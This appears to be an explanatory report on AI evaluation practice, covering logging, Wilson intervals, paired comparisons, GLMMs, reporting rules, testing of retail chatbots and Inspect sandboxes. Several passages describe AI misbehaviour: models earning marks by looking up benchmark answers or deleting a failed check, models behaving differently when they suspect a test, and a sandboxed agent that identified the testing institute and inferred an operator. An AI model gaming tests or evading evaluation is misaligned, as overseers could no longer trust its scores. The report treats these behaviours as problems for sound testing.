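Before starting, the evaluator can preregister the planned experiments by writing them down and having them reviewed. This makes it harder to change the research question after seeing the results. NAAIMES then advises small trial runs, which reveal faults before the evaluator has paid for thousands of model answers. Using established testing software such as Inspect or Moonshot reduces the risk of errors that comes with writing new code.

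The evaluator should keep complete logs of the model's answers and the judge's marking. Each log should include the model version, provider, prompts, settings and exact version of the test code, and state whether it comes from a trial or the final run. Without these details, a colleague who later finds a strange score may be unable to tell whether the model or the test was at fault.

Reading the logs is the main way to find out why an answer was marked wrong. Sometimes the answer was correct but in an unexpected format, or the model refused to answer a harmless question. Software can search thousands of transcripts for such cases, but if the search uses a language model, people should check a sample of its findings.

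Models can also cheat by earning marks without doing the task. A model with internet access may look up the benchmark's answers, and one that writes software may delete the check it has failed. The score then overstates the model's ability. Evaluators can reduce the problem by cutting off internet access where the task does not need it and running the model in a sealed-off environment.

A model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, so its score could be better or worse than its performance in normal use. Sometimes a model writes that it thinks it is being evaluated, and NAAIMES wants evaluators to report this with the results. But a model may react to the same cues without mentioning them, and researchers have no settled way of measuring that. A transcript in which the model doesn't mention being evaluated is therefore weak evidence that the test conditions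 had no effect.

One check that NAAIMES recommends looks too weak for its purpose. To find out whether a provider is serving a degraded version of a model, it suggests running the exploratory set and seeing whether the results broadly match published scores. But a model whose success rate has dropped from 90% to 70% will still answer all of five questions correctly about 17% of the time. Five questions are enough to detect a model that produces gibberish, but detecting a moderate decline requires something like the tuning set.

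### How precise a score is

Even a flawless test uses a limited number of questions, and a different selection would have produced a different score. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. ISED does not name its formula, but the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives these figures:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

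Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval contains every underlying success rate for which the observed score would be within 1.96 standard errors of that rate. For p = 0.83 and n = 100, the calculation is:

1. z² is 3.84, so the divisor is 1 + 0.0384 = 1.0384.
2. The centre of the interval is (0.83 + 0.0192) ÷ 1.0384 = 0.818.
3. The square root is √(0.001411 + 0.000096) = 0.0388.
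4. The distance from the centre to each end is 1.96 × 0.0388 ÷ 1.0384 = 0.073.
5. The interval is 0.818 ± 0.073, or about 74% to 89%.

The centre is slightly below 83% because the formula pulls scores towards 50%. This is useful for scores near 100%. A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a model with 100 correct answers out of 100 an interval of zero width, as though the model could never fail. The Wilson interval for the same model runs from about 96% to 100%.

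The interval is a range for the model's underlying success rate on questions like these. ISED describes it more loosely as the range of scores to expect from repeating the test with different but similar questions, but the score on another 100 questions could vary a little more. If an evaluator calculated many intervals this way, about 95% of them would contain the true rate. The calculation treats the 100 questions as independent draws from a larger population. If 20 of them concern the same paragraph, the model may get them all right or all wrong, and the real uncertainty is greater.

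Splitting a small benchmark three ways leaves few questions for the final score, which makes the interval wide. If 25 questions remain and a model answers 21 correctly, the interval runs from about 65% to 94%. No formula can correct for poorly chosen questions, so even a precise score is not useful if the benchmark is irrelevant.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model answers 87 of the same 100 questions correctly. Its Wilson interval is 79–92%, which overlaps heavily with the first model's 74–89%. ISED uses these two scores to warn that there may be no statistical reason to think one model is better. The warning is correct here, but overlap is only a rough check.

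With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the intervals would be 80.5–85.2% and 84.8–88.9%, which still overlap slightly. But the 4-point difference between the models has its own 95% interval of about 1 to 7 points, even if each model had answered a separate set of questions. That interval excludes zero, so the evidence favours the second model. The overlap test misses this because it in effect assumes that one score was too low by chance and the other too high at the same time, which is less likely than either alone.

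A paired analysis is better still when both models have answered the same questions. Questions that are so easy that both models get them right, or so hard that both get them wrong, don't show which model is better. The evaluator can set these aside and look only at the questions that exactly one model got right. The scores of 83 and 87 could come from a few such questions or from many.

| Result on the 100 questions | Nearly identical answers | Many disagreements |
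|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 83 | 73 |
| Only the 83% model right | 0 | 10 |
| Only the 87% model right | 4 | 14 |
| Both models wrong | 13 | 3 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good | 12.5% | 54% |

If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. Four tosses will all land the same way one time in eight, and 24 tosses will split 14 to 10 or more unevenly more than half the time. Neither pattern is good evidence that the models differ, but the left-hand one, four out of four, is more suggestive. Anyone who sees only the two totals cannot tell which pattern occurred.

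Now suppose the second model answers the same 83 questions and eight more, for a score of 91. If the two models were equally good, the eight questions on which they differ would be like coin tosses, and all eight would fall the same way less than 1% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that the second model is better. A comparison that ignored the pairing would put the difference anywhere from about −1 to 17 points, which doesn't rule out a tie. Keeping the result for each question takes the evaluator almost no extra work, and in this example it changes the conclusion.

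Comparing many models also makes false positives more likely. A table of 22 models contains 231 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still find differences in about a dozen pairs. The evalstats software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* widens the intervals to allow for this and marks groups of models that are statistically tied.

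### The mixed models of NIST AI 800-3

NIST's February 2026 report on statistics for evaluators, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two meanings of a score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on exactly the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The Canadian interval concerns generalised accuracy, which is normally what a buyer wants to know.

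The margin of error depends on whether the test is meant to measure a model's accuracy on the benchmark itself or on similar questions, known as generalised accuracy. For the benchmark itself, the only uncertainty comes from the model's varying answers to the same question, and repeated attempts can reduce it almost to nothing. For generalised accuracy, the choice of questions adds uncertainty that repeats cannot remove. A clear difference between two models on a benchmark may therefore not be good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

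Keller and colleagues' main proposal is to analyse results with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, a GLMM gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and combines them to predict the chance of a correct answer:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

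The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Adding to or subtracting from the log-odds always leaves the predicted chance between 0% and 100%. A model with an 83% chance on a question of average difficulty has log-odds of about 1.6. On a question one unit more difficult, its log-odds are 0.6 and its chance is 64%. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a bell-shaped distribution, so its conclusions can extend to questions that are not in the benchmark.

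The researchers tried this on simulated data and on 22 leading models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). For generalised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a GLMM gave similar scores to simpler methods but narrower confidence intervals, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work. The intervals from the usual simple average were also valid but were the widest. Averaging several attempts at each question gave intervals between the two in width.

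The difficulty estimates showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the models. They also showed that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or some of the labels are wrong. In both cases, an evaluator who picks questions labelled "hard" may not get questions that are hard for a model.

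A GLMM can also separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at one question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading small tables about penguins and one on spotting invalid arguments. The table questions differed more in difficulty, with some much harder than others, but results on any one question were more consistent than on the argument task. A company could try to identify the difficult kinds of table and send them to a person, but it would have more trouble predicting which arguments a model would get wrong.

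The added precision depends on more assumptions. The bell-shaped distribution may fit badly, for example if a benchmark's questions are mostly very easy or very hard. NIST says GLMMs provide some ways of checking the assumptions, but someone has to run the checks and understand the results.

The choice of method can matter a good deal in a close comparison. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers. A paired analysis that averaged the results for each paper found a borderline difference in factual correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2, with a p-value of 0.046. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if no real difference exists.) A GLMM that used each review comment separately gave a p-value below 0.001. For a small evaluator, a Wilson interval with a paired comparison will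 usually be enough. The GLMM is most worthwhile for a large benchmark with many models and several attempts at each question.

### What a report should disclose and withhold

In its guidance, Canada's ISED asks that a test report state, at a minimum, the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. An evaluator who works for the model's developer should say so, because readers may then want a second opinion.

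Under "method", ISED asks for the formula or code behind the score, the prompt and version of any judge model, and how much people checked its marks. The description of the questions should include their subjects, languages and age, and whether they are public. Age matters because a model can lose marks for naming the current prime minister if the question was written before the office changed hands. Readers also need confidence intervals and a warning if the benchmark is close to saturation.

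ISED recommends withholding three kinds of material. The first is questions about making weapons or attacking computers, which could help someone do either. The second is detailed accounts of how testers defeated a model's safeguards, which criminals could copy. The third is ordinary test questions, which are harmless in themselves but could contaminate models' training data if published. For sensitive datasets, the evaluator can explain how the questions were made and checked, and perhaps supply invented examples.

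How much detail a report includes depends on its audience. A developer may need the exact prompt that defeated its safeguards so that it can fix the fault, and a government institute may receive sensitive details under controls. The public version should still contain enough for a reader to judge the result.

ISED observes that developers can use published test questions to generate similar training material, so only withholding a large share of a test set substantially reduces the risk of models training on such material. How large that share must be is an open question. Withholding questions also prevents other evaluators from fully repeating the test, and errors in a private answer key may go uncorrected for years. Publishing transcripts, which the NIST draft treats as an emerging practice, makes checking easier but also reveals the questions. ISED's partial solution is to have impartial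 outside bodies, including the national institutes, hold private questions and run the tests. Readers would then have to rely on those bodies' care because they could not inspect the questions themselves.

### The objection that NIST neglects reliability

Civil rights organisations commended NIST's draft in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and hoped to strengthen and expand it. Researchers at Princeton University made the most substantial criticism. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they argue that evaluators measure almost only accuracy, and that NIST should give reliability equal standing.

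They define reliability as four properties. A consistent system gives the same result when it repeats a task. A robust one still works when a request is reworded or a connection is faulty. A predictable one can indicate when it is likely to be wrong, and a safe one fails without doing serious damage. Two systems with 90% accuracy can differ in all four. For example, if a system always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, its owner can give those tasks to people, which isn't possible if it fails on a different tenth each time.

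The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy on standard benchmarks rose steadily, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Simple rewordings of an instruction could make an agent fail even when it handled technical faults well. The researchers also analysed full transcripts from a benchmark of simulated customer service and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across all the models.

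The researchers also found that some of the benchmark's official answers were wrong, so an agent that was confident and correct could look overconfident. When they used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents scored better on predictability. Mistakes in the answer key can thus distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy.

"Neglects" slightly overstates the problem with NIST's draft, which notes that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness, lists the number of attempts as a setting, and mentions measuring worst-case behaviour. The complaint is about emphasis, because an evaluator could follow the draft and still run each task only once and report an average. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs and reworded prompts to be a basic part of the protocol. They call their findings preliminary, and their evidence comes from agents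 tested on a limited set of benchmarks, with models that are now at least a year old.

The main argument for repeating tests is persuasive. A company that lets a model act without supervision needs to know whether it will work on the next attempt, and an average over many tasks does not show this. But repetition is expensive, because running every task five times in each of three wordings means generating and marking 15 times as many answers. An evaluator with little money could first run every task once and then repeat a random sample, which would at least show whether inconsistency is worth investigating.

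### Tests that the Network's guidance does not cover

NAAIMES does not cover the interpretation of results, red-teaming (in which testers attack a system to find weaknesses) or tests of agents, although many of the same practices apply to red-teaming and agent tests. For agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft and academic work.

Human uplift studies are also outside the scope. They measure how much better people perform a task with AI than without it, for instance with only an internet search. A model's score on biology questions cannot measure this, because a novice may misunderstand a correct answer and an expert may not need it. In November 2026 NIST's centre, CAISSI, released a separate draft on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

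The Network's document does not help evaluators build a benchmark if they cannot find a suitable one. NIST released a draft on that subject in August and accepted comments until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as a four-stage method that organisations can use to develop assessments suited to their own objectives.

Propensity, meaning how likely a model or system is to behave in a certain way, is probably the exclusion that matters most to ordinary companies. A capability test can show that a model is able to read a returns policy and answer correctly, but the retailer's 1% is a guess at a propensity. Measuring that rate requires the same separate question sets, checks on the judge and confidence intervals, with questions that come from the shop.

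## Testing an application in the setting where it will be used

The retailer's customers will use the whole assistant, not the model alone, and each part added to the model can spoil a good answer. The search may fetch the furniture policy for a customer who asked about headphones. A filter may block a polite complaint because it quotes a rude product name. The added parts can also make the assistant safer than the model, for instance when a filter blocks a false promise. The assistant could therefore be better or worse than the model's benchmark score indicates.

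IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) sets out a voluntary method for testing these applications before launch. It covers five risks: inaccurate answers, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are messages written to make an application ignore its safeguards. In July 2026 Singapore AISI published a version adapted for evaluators, with more advice on agents.

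### Choosing the risks and copying the working environment

In this method, the team first lists the common ways people will use the application. It then checks which of the five risks apply to each use and ranks those risks by the legal, reputational or physical harm that a bad answer could do. CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, followed these steps with IMDA's guidance. It ranked wrong emissions figures first and also listed the possibility that someone would manipulate the software into reporting zero emissions.

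The retailer's highest-priority risk is that its assistant will invent policies. Data leakage also matters because the assistant can read order records and might show one customer another's address. Bias is a lower priority while the assistant only explains refunds, but it would become a higher one if the assistant began to decide who gets them. IMDA recommends a small test even for risks that seem minor.

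The team then builds a test environment that matches the real one. According to Singapore AISI, evaluators should access the system the same way its users do, with the same filters, tools and memory of past conversations. They should also isolate the test from live systems. The retailer would give the assistant a copy of its order database, so that a test conversation can't change a real customer's order.

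Isolation matters more for agents, which can do damage as well as say something false. An agent might refund the wrong order, or tell the customer that it has sent a refund when it has done nothing. A tester who reads only the conversation will miss the second fault, so the test also has to check the database afterwards. Singapore AISI adds that testers can mark each step when the agent must follow a fixed procedure, but should mark the outcome when it may choose its own route, because an unexpected route may still be a good one.

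### Writing the test conversations

The test cases should resemble the messages customers will send, including spelling mistakes, vague complaints and follow-up questions. IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases where the stakes are higher. Some questions should be outside what the application is meant to handle. In one of the kit's examples, a shop's chatbot answers a question about returning a television and declines to discuss whether parents are responsible for their children's crimes.

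Few companies have enough suitable test questions, so testers often use a language model to produce more from a small set written by people. Fourtitude, which supplies customer-service chatbots in South-East Asia, wrote 68 questions on sensitive subjects such as race and religion, and its tester, AIDX, expanded them into 680 adversarial prompts. This widens coverage with little extra work, but the 680 prompts are not independent, so the usual margin of error would be too narrow.

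Testers can also generate questions from the application's own documents, but a question generated from the retailer's returns policy can nearly always be answered from that policy. An assistant probably invents rules most often when the customer asks about something the policy does not mention, such as a gift bought with a voucher. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency, tests for this by removing pieces of information from the knowledge base one at a time and recording whether the application still tries to answer.

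The retailer's 400 test conversations need to include refund questions in the same proportion as real enquiries, because the register's 2% limit covers all conversations. If a quarter of customers ask about refunds and the assistant invents policies only in those conversations, a 6% failure rate on refund questions is 1.5% overall, which is within the limit.

### Graders and metrics

As in model tests, simple software can mark fixed wording, such as a standard refusal message, while free text needs people or a language model as judge. A long answer may be only partly right, so IMDA suggests splitting it into separate claims and calculating two figures:

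precision = accurate claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

completeness = accurate claims in the answer ÷ claims in the expected answer

One of the kit's examples, an answer about returning wireless headphones, contains five claims, including a 14-day deadline and a rule that the customer pays for postage. If four of the five are accurate and the expected answer has six claims, precision is 80% and completeness is 67%. IMDA says that a question-answering application may put precision ahead of completeness, since users can ask again if something is missing. That is risky advice for a shop, because a customer who is told about the refund but not the 14-day deadline has no reason to ask again.

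The retailer also has to choose whether to count errors by claim, answer or conversation. If 99% of claims are accurate, the average answer contains five claims, and errors occur independently, about 5% of answers contain at least one error. A supplier could honestly advertise 99% accuracy, but the retailer needs an error rate per conversation for its risk register.

Where no expected answer exists, testers can measure grounding, the share of an answer's claims that the supplied documents support. But if someone has loaded last year's returns policy, an answer can be fully grounded and still wrong. The retailer should therefore check answers against the current policy, whichever version the assistant was given.

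When failures are rare, even a good automated judge's results need a lot of human checking. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of good conversations, a test with 394 good conversations and 6 bad ones would produce about eight false alarms, more than the real failures. With only 400 transcripts, the retailer can have staff read them all.

### The retailer's test result

The staff find an invented policy in 6 of the 400 conversations, a rate of 1.5%. The Wilson method described earlier gives a 95% interval of 0.7% to 3.2%. The team can now replace the guess in its register with this estimate.

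| | Failure rate | Cases a month | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff guess before the test | 1% | 200 | £6,000 |
| Test, lower end of the interval | 0.7% | 140 | £4,100 |
| Test, measured rate | 1.5% | 300 | £9,000 |
| Threshold in the register | 2% | 400 | £12,000 |
| Test, upper end of the interval | 3.2% | 650 | £19,400 |

(The cases and costs at the two ends come from the unrounded rates.)

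The guess was not bad, but it was a third below the measured rate. The assistant also passes, because the register requires a test showing a rate below 2%. However, the result is only weak evidence that the true rate is below 2%. If the true rate were exactly 2%, a test of this size would still find six or fewer failures about three times in ten.

A stricter finance director could require the whole interval to lie below 2%. The assistant could then fail in at most two of 400 conversations. If its true failure rate is 1.5%, the retailer would need about 3,000 conversations to show that the rate is below the limit, which is more than most shops would review before launching a chatbot.

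The retailer can get a more precise answer from the same number of transcripts by testing only the enquiries where failures occur. Suppose again that a quarter of enquiries concern refunds and that invented policies occur only there. If all 400 test conversations are about refunds and 24 of them fail, the failure rate among refund conversations is 6%, with an interval of 4.1–8.8%. Dividing by four gives an overall rate of 1.5%, with an interval of roughly 1.0–2.2%, which is less than half as wide as before. This works only if the retailer knows the share of refund enquiries and is right that the other conversations are safe, which a small separate sample could check.

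### Zero tolerance or a comparison with staff

The retailer set its 2% limit before the test, as IMDA recommends, so that nobody could move it to fit the result. But IMDA allows changes afterwards if the team documents its evidence. It describes two main ways to choose a limit.

A hard gate allows no failures at all in the test. IMDA reserves it for severe or irreversible harm and for illegal content, where the team should fix every failure and test again. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines a gate with an ordinary pass mark. Its default is 95% safe responses across a bank of 1,600 prompts, but a single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score. (The prompts are attempts to provoke bad answers, so a 5% failure rate on them does not mean that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong.)

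Zero tolerance for failures is stricter when there are more test cases. The table shows the upper bound on the failure rate of the retailer's assistant if a test finds no failures. This bound is the highest rate that would still be plausible at 95% confidence.

| Conversations, all without a failure | Upper bound on the true rate | Chance that an assistant failing 1.5% of the time gets this result |
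|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 47% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 22% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 5% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.2% |

An assistant that fails in 1.5% of conversations has nearly a 50% chance of passing a zero-tolerance test of 50 prompts, the upper end of IMDA's minimum range for a narrow topic. Tests of that size are good for finding common faults quickly. An assistant with a clean result in 400 conversations could still invent 150 policies a month, at a cost of £4,500.

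This kind of testing cannot reliably find very rare faults. IMDA says in a footnote that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts, but the correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would miss such a fault more than a third of the time. For rare and serious failures, a team has to rely more on deliberately attacking the system and limiting what it can do.

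The alternative to a gate is a comparative threshold, which requires the new application to do at least as well as the people it replaces, its previous version, a similar product or the underlying model. For invented refund policies, a comparison with staff is the more sensible standard, because staff also get policies wrong and the retailer has always tolerated this. But the comparison takes nearly as much work as the test itself, because someone has to mark a comparable set of staff conversations by the same rules, without knowing which answers came from people.

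The comparison may also be inconclusive. If staff stated a false policy in 8 of 400 conversations, the assistant's 6 would look better, but the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 2.3 percentage points in the assistant's favour to 1.3 points against it. The retailer could say that it had found no sign that the assistant was worse, but not that the assistant was better.

IMDA also suggests that a team with nothing to compare against could set its limit after quickly trying the application on a sample of the questions. A limit set this way may largely reflect how well the application already performs, rather than how well it needs to perform. The retailer avoided this problem by basing its limit on a monthly loss of £12,000, which the finance director had approved before anyone had seen a result.

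The team still needs to read the failures under either kind of limit. Six answers that each promised an extra week for returns would cost little. But if one of the six had told a customer that she could not return a faulty heater, the team might well stop the launch because of that answer, then add that type of answer to its hard gates.

### Finding the part that failed

IMDA follows tests of the whole product with tests of its components, because a team cannot work out what to repair from a failure rate alone. The retailer's assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search tool finds relevant passages in the shop's documents and the language model writes an answer from them. IMDA compares such a system to a student in an open-book exam, who can lose marks by turning to the wrong chapter or by misreading the right one.

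The team can tell from the logs which of these happened, if it has kept the passages retrieved for each question. Suppose that in four of the six failures the search missed the relevant part of the returns policy, and in the other two it found the right passage but the model added an exception that wasn't there. The team could address the first four by dividing the documents differently or changing the search method, and the other two by telling the model more firmly to use only the supplied text. Rewriting the model's instructions would do little for the first four, but a team that had seen only the 1.5% figure might have spent a week doing that.

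The team can measure the search tool on its own by listing the passages each question needs and calculating the share it finds. IMDA suggests concentrating on this figure at first, because language models are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant passages. If the tool finds nearly everything and the answers are still poor, it may be sending the model too much text. The team can also switch a component off and run the test again to see how much the product depends on it.

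Some correct answers also need checking. If the search finds nothing useful, the assistant might still correctly say that customers have 30 days to return a jumper, basing this on what many shops allow. That answer would become wrong if the retailer changed its return period.

After a repair, the team should run the same 400 conversations again to check that the change has not broken anything else. As with a tuning set, the new score would overstate the assistant's performance, so the team needs new conversations to estimate its failure rate fairly.

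### Trials with real applications

Much of Singapore's advice comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these 33 organisations were in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Britain, France, Taiwan and the US. Each tester had to be independent of the company that built or deployed the application, and had to test the application as well as the model inside it.

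Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, seven of them only in trial versions or with selected users. Twelve served the organisation's own staff and five served outsiders. In 12 cases a person took part in the application's work, for example by checking a draft before it went to a client. Changi General Hospital's tool summarised medical reports, and Standard Chartered's drafted emails to wealthy clients.

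Inaccurate or incomplete output was the most common concern. Many of the 17 tests used more than one method. Ten used simulated scenarios, nine used test data specific to the application, seven used red-teaming, and only five used ready-made benchmarks, mainly for general risks such as offensive content. At Changi Airport, testers also counted the questions that the airport's chatbot wrongly refused to answer, which a test for harmful content would score as successes.

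The organisers concluded that testers should spend time deciding which risks matter, expect to create the test data, look inside the application as well as at its output, and use language models as judges only with careful design and human checks. They also found that testers needed human experts at every stage. The individual cases support the lesson about data well. Advai tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run fact-checking service on WhatsApp, first with public collections of attacks and then with 386 more that people wrote to suit the service. IMDA reports that the custom attacks were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

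IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the test results, so the pilot cannot show how often such applications fail. It also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether testing made the products safer. The participants were volunteers that already had a working product and were willing to let outsiders examine it, so they are probably more careful than the average company. The organisers hoped to help start a market for outside testing, which would benefit the testing firms. The report is most useful as a description of what competent testers do when a company cooperates. Only five of the applications served the public, and these are the most relevant to the retailer.

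A Global AI Assurance Sandbox followed the pilot. Singapore AISI refers evaluators, particularly outside testers with limited resources, to the case studies from both.

NIST's trial, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), instead examined how to measure what happens when people use an application. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) divides the work into three levels. Model testing confirms that the application can do what its maker claims, red-teaming stress-tests it, and field testing examines how people use it in ordinary conditions. At the retailer, a field test might reveal that customers read "you may be eligible for a refund" as a promise, a fault that marking the text alone would miss.

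*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, ARIA 0.1, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The testers used three scenarios, called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. The scenarios are harmless stand-ins for real risks. For example, testing whether an application avoids giving away the plot of a television series stands in for testing whether it can keep information secret. People labelled the dialogues, and the testers filled in questionnaires about their experience. The researchers combined the data using "measurement trees", which build up an overall measure from more specific ones. According to JD Supra's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, the resulting score, CoRIx, covers ten dimensions, seven of them from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

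Seven volunteered applications are enough to try out a procedure but far too few to show how safe applications are in general. Doing well with TV spoilers also doesn't prove that a product can protect medical records. NIST did not intend the scores for such purposes. An interview published by AFCEA, an American association for defence communications and electronics, describes ARIA as a research programme that is not designed for oversight, reporting or certification. Copying ARIA would also be expensive for an ordinary company, which would need people to use the product, label the conversations and answer questionnaires. The retailer could borrow the cheapest part and ask 20 customers, after a trial conversation, what they think the returns policy is.

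### Designing an assessment from the objective or from a list

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released as a draft in August, sets out a more general, four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation puts a system through "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks", the draft's term for units tied to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

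*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists four stages: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. The retailer would first write down the decision it faces, which is whether the assistant may handle refund conversations. It would then define what counts as an invented policy and design the events, perhaps the 400 conversations and a small trial with customers. After running them, it would ask what the results justify. The 1.5% result, for instance, justifies a launch under the register's rule but does not show how the assistant would handle a product recall.

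Marks, a risk consultant, approves of the draft because it does not list tests that every system must pass. In his experience, organisations get good at proving that they completed an assessment without proving that they assessed the right risk. The draft also warns of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it their target. Marks suggests that managers ask what the team was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, what limited the results and what it left untested. A manager with no technical training could put these questions to a supplier.

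However, the method demands a lot from its users, because a company that does not know which risks to look for may write a clear objective that misses the important one. The draft was also unsettled when NIST invited comments, even on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

Japan's guide starts from a list instead. Japan AISI's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), or "Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety", is mainly for managers at companies that develop AI systems or supply them to others. Since its first edition in 2024 it has set out ten perspectives, or subjects to examine:

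- harmful output
- false information and manipulation
- fairness
- high-risk or unintended uses
- privacy
- security
- explainability
- robustness
- data quality
- whether others can verify the system

For each subject the guide describes the condition to aim for and gives examples of questions to check.

The July 2026 edition adds an eleventh perspective, on observing and controlling agents. The institute reviewed 34 documents, extracted more than 200 descriptions of risks and matched them to the parts of a typical agent. The new questions include whether an agent can reach only the information and tools it needs, and whether the operator can observe and control dangerous actions such as deleting files. The guide covers effects on users and on the outside systems an agent connects to, but not wider effects on society. It recommends repeated evaluation and says experts who did not work on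 the system can make the result more objective.

A list is better at reminding people of what they have forgotten. The retailer's team was preoccupied with refunds, and without the heading on privacy it might never have tested whether the assistant reveals other customers' orders. But, as Marks describes, a team can answer every question on a list briefly and learn little. The two approaches can be combined. A company could use the Japanese perspectives to choose its risks, NIST's stages to connect the tests to a decision, and Singapore's kit, the most practical of the three, for the tests themselves.

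### The cost of tailoring

The more closely a test fits one product, the less useful its result is for judging any other. Suppose one supplier reports invented policies in 1.5% of conversations and another reports 4%. If the second supplier tested only refund conversations, and these make up a quarter of all enquiries, its overall rate could be as low as 1%. The two suppliers may also disagree about whether a vague answer counts as an invented policy.

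Singapore AISI lists comparability as an unsolved problem and calls for shared standards for reporting results. IMDA hopes that benchmarks for particular industries and countries will eventually let people rank applications as they now rank models. NIST is also looking for a balance, although GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that future versions of ARIA will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk. An adjusted score is more useful to the agency that sets it, but two agencies could then give the same product different scores.

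The retailer can avoid this problem when choosing between two products by running its own 400 conversations on both. The problem mainly affects people who did not run the test, such as a regulator looking for the worst products in a market or a small shop that cannot afford its own test and wants to rely on someone else's. A common ranking would help them only if its questions resembled those their customers ask. Shared reporting rules seem a better first step, since they would cost little and leave each company free to test what it needs. If the reports had given the mix of conversations, the definition of a failure and the number of cases, readers could have seen that the 1.5% and the 4% measured different things.

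## Shared testing software and public test services

To run the same 400 conversations on two rival assistants, the retailer needs a program that sends the messages, collects and marks the answers, and keeps a record. Its programmers could write one, but public bodies in Britain and Singapore offer such software for free. In the United States, NIST has begun offering to run tests itself, on data that developers have not seen.

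### One test in Inspect

Britain's AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) described it at the time as a way to assess specific capabilities of individual models. An Inspect evaluation consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer, according to the software's documentation (AISI, *Inspect*).

The dataset is usually a table with one column for the input and one for the target, which is the right answer or guidance for marking. Suppose one of the retailer's inputs is "What is the last day I can return the jumper from order 1182?" The order arrived on 3 November and the shop allows 30 days, so the target is 3 December.

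The solver produces the answer. The simplest solver sends the message to a model and collects the reply. AISI also allows a solver to be a full agent that uses tools over many turns. The retailer could easily make the mistake of using the simplest solver, which would call the bought model without the shop's instructions, returns policy or filters. The score would then measure only the model. To test the assistant, a programmer has to connect Inspect to the whole product.

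The assistant has to look up the order to answer this question. In this test, it searches a copy of the order records inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model's actions can affect. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), AISI explains that the model and Inspect both run outside the sandbox. When the model requests a search, Inspect sends the command into the sandbox and passes the result back.

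AISI supplies three kinds of sandbox. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with, Kubernetes can simulate more complex environments, and Proxmox gives each high-risk test a separate virtual machine. Teams also have to decide which tools the model may use, how strongly to protect the host computer and how much network access to allow. The jumper question needs only one search tool and the simplest sandbox, with no internet access.

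Test environments vary in how fully they isolate a model. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. A model can use such information to recognise that it is being tested.

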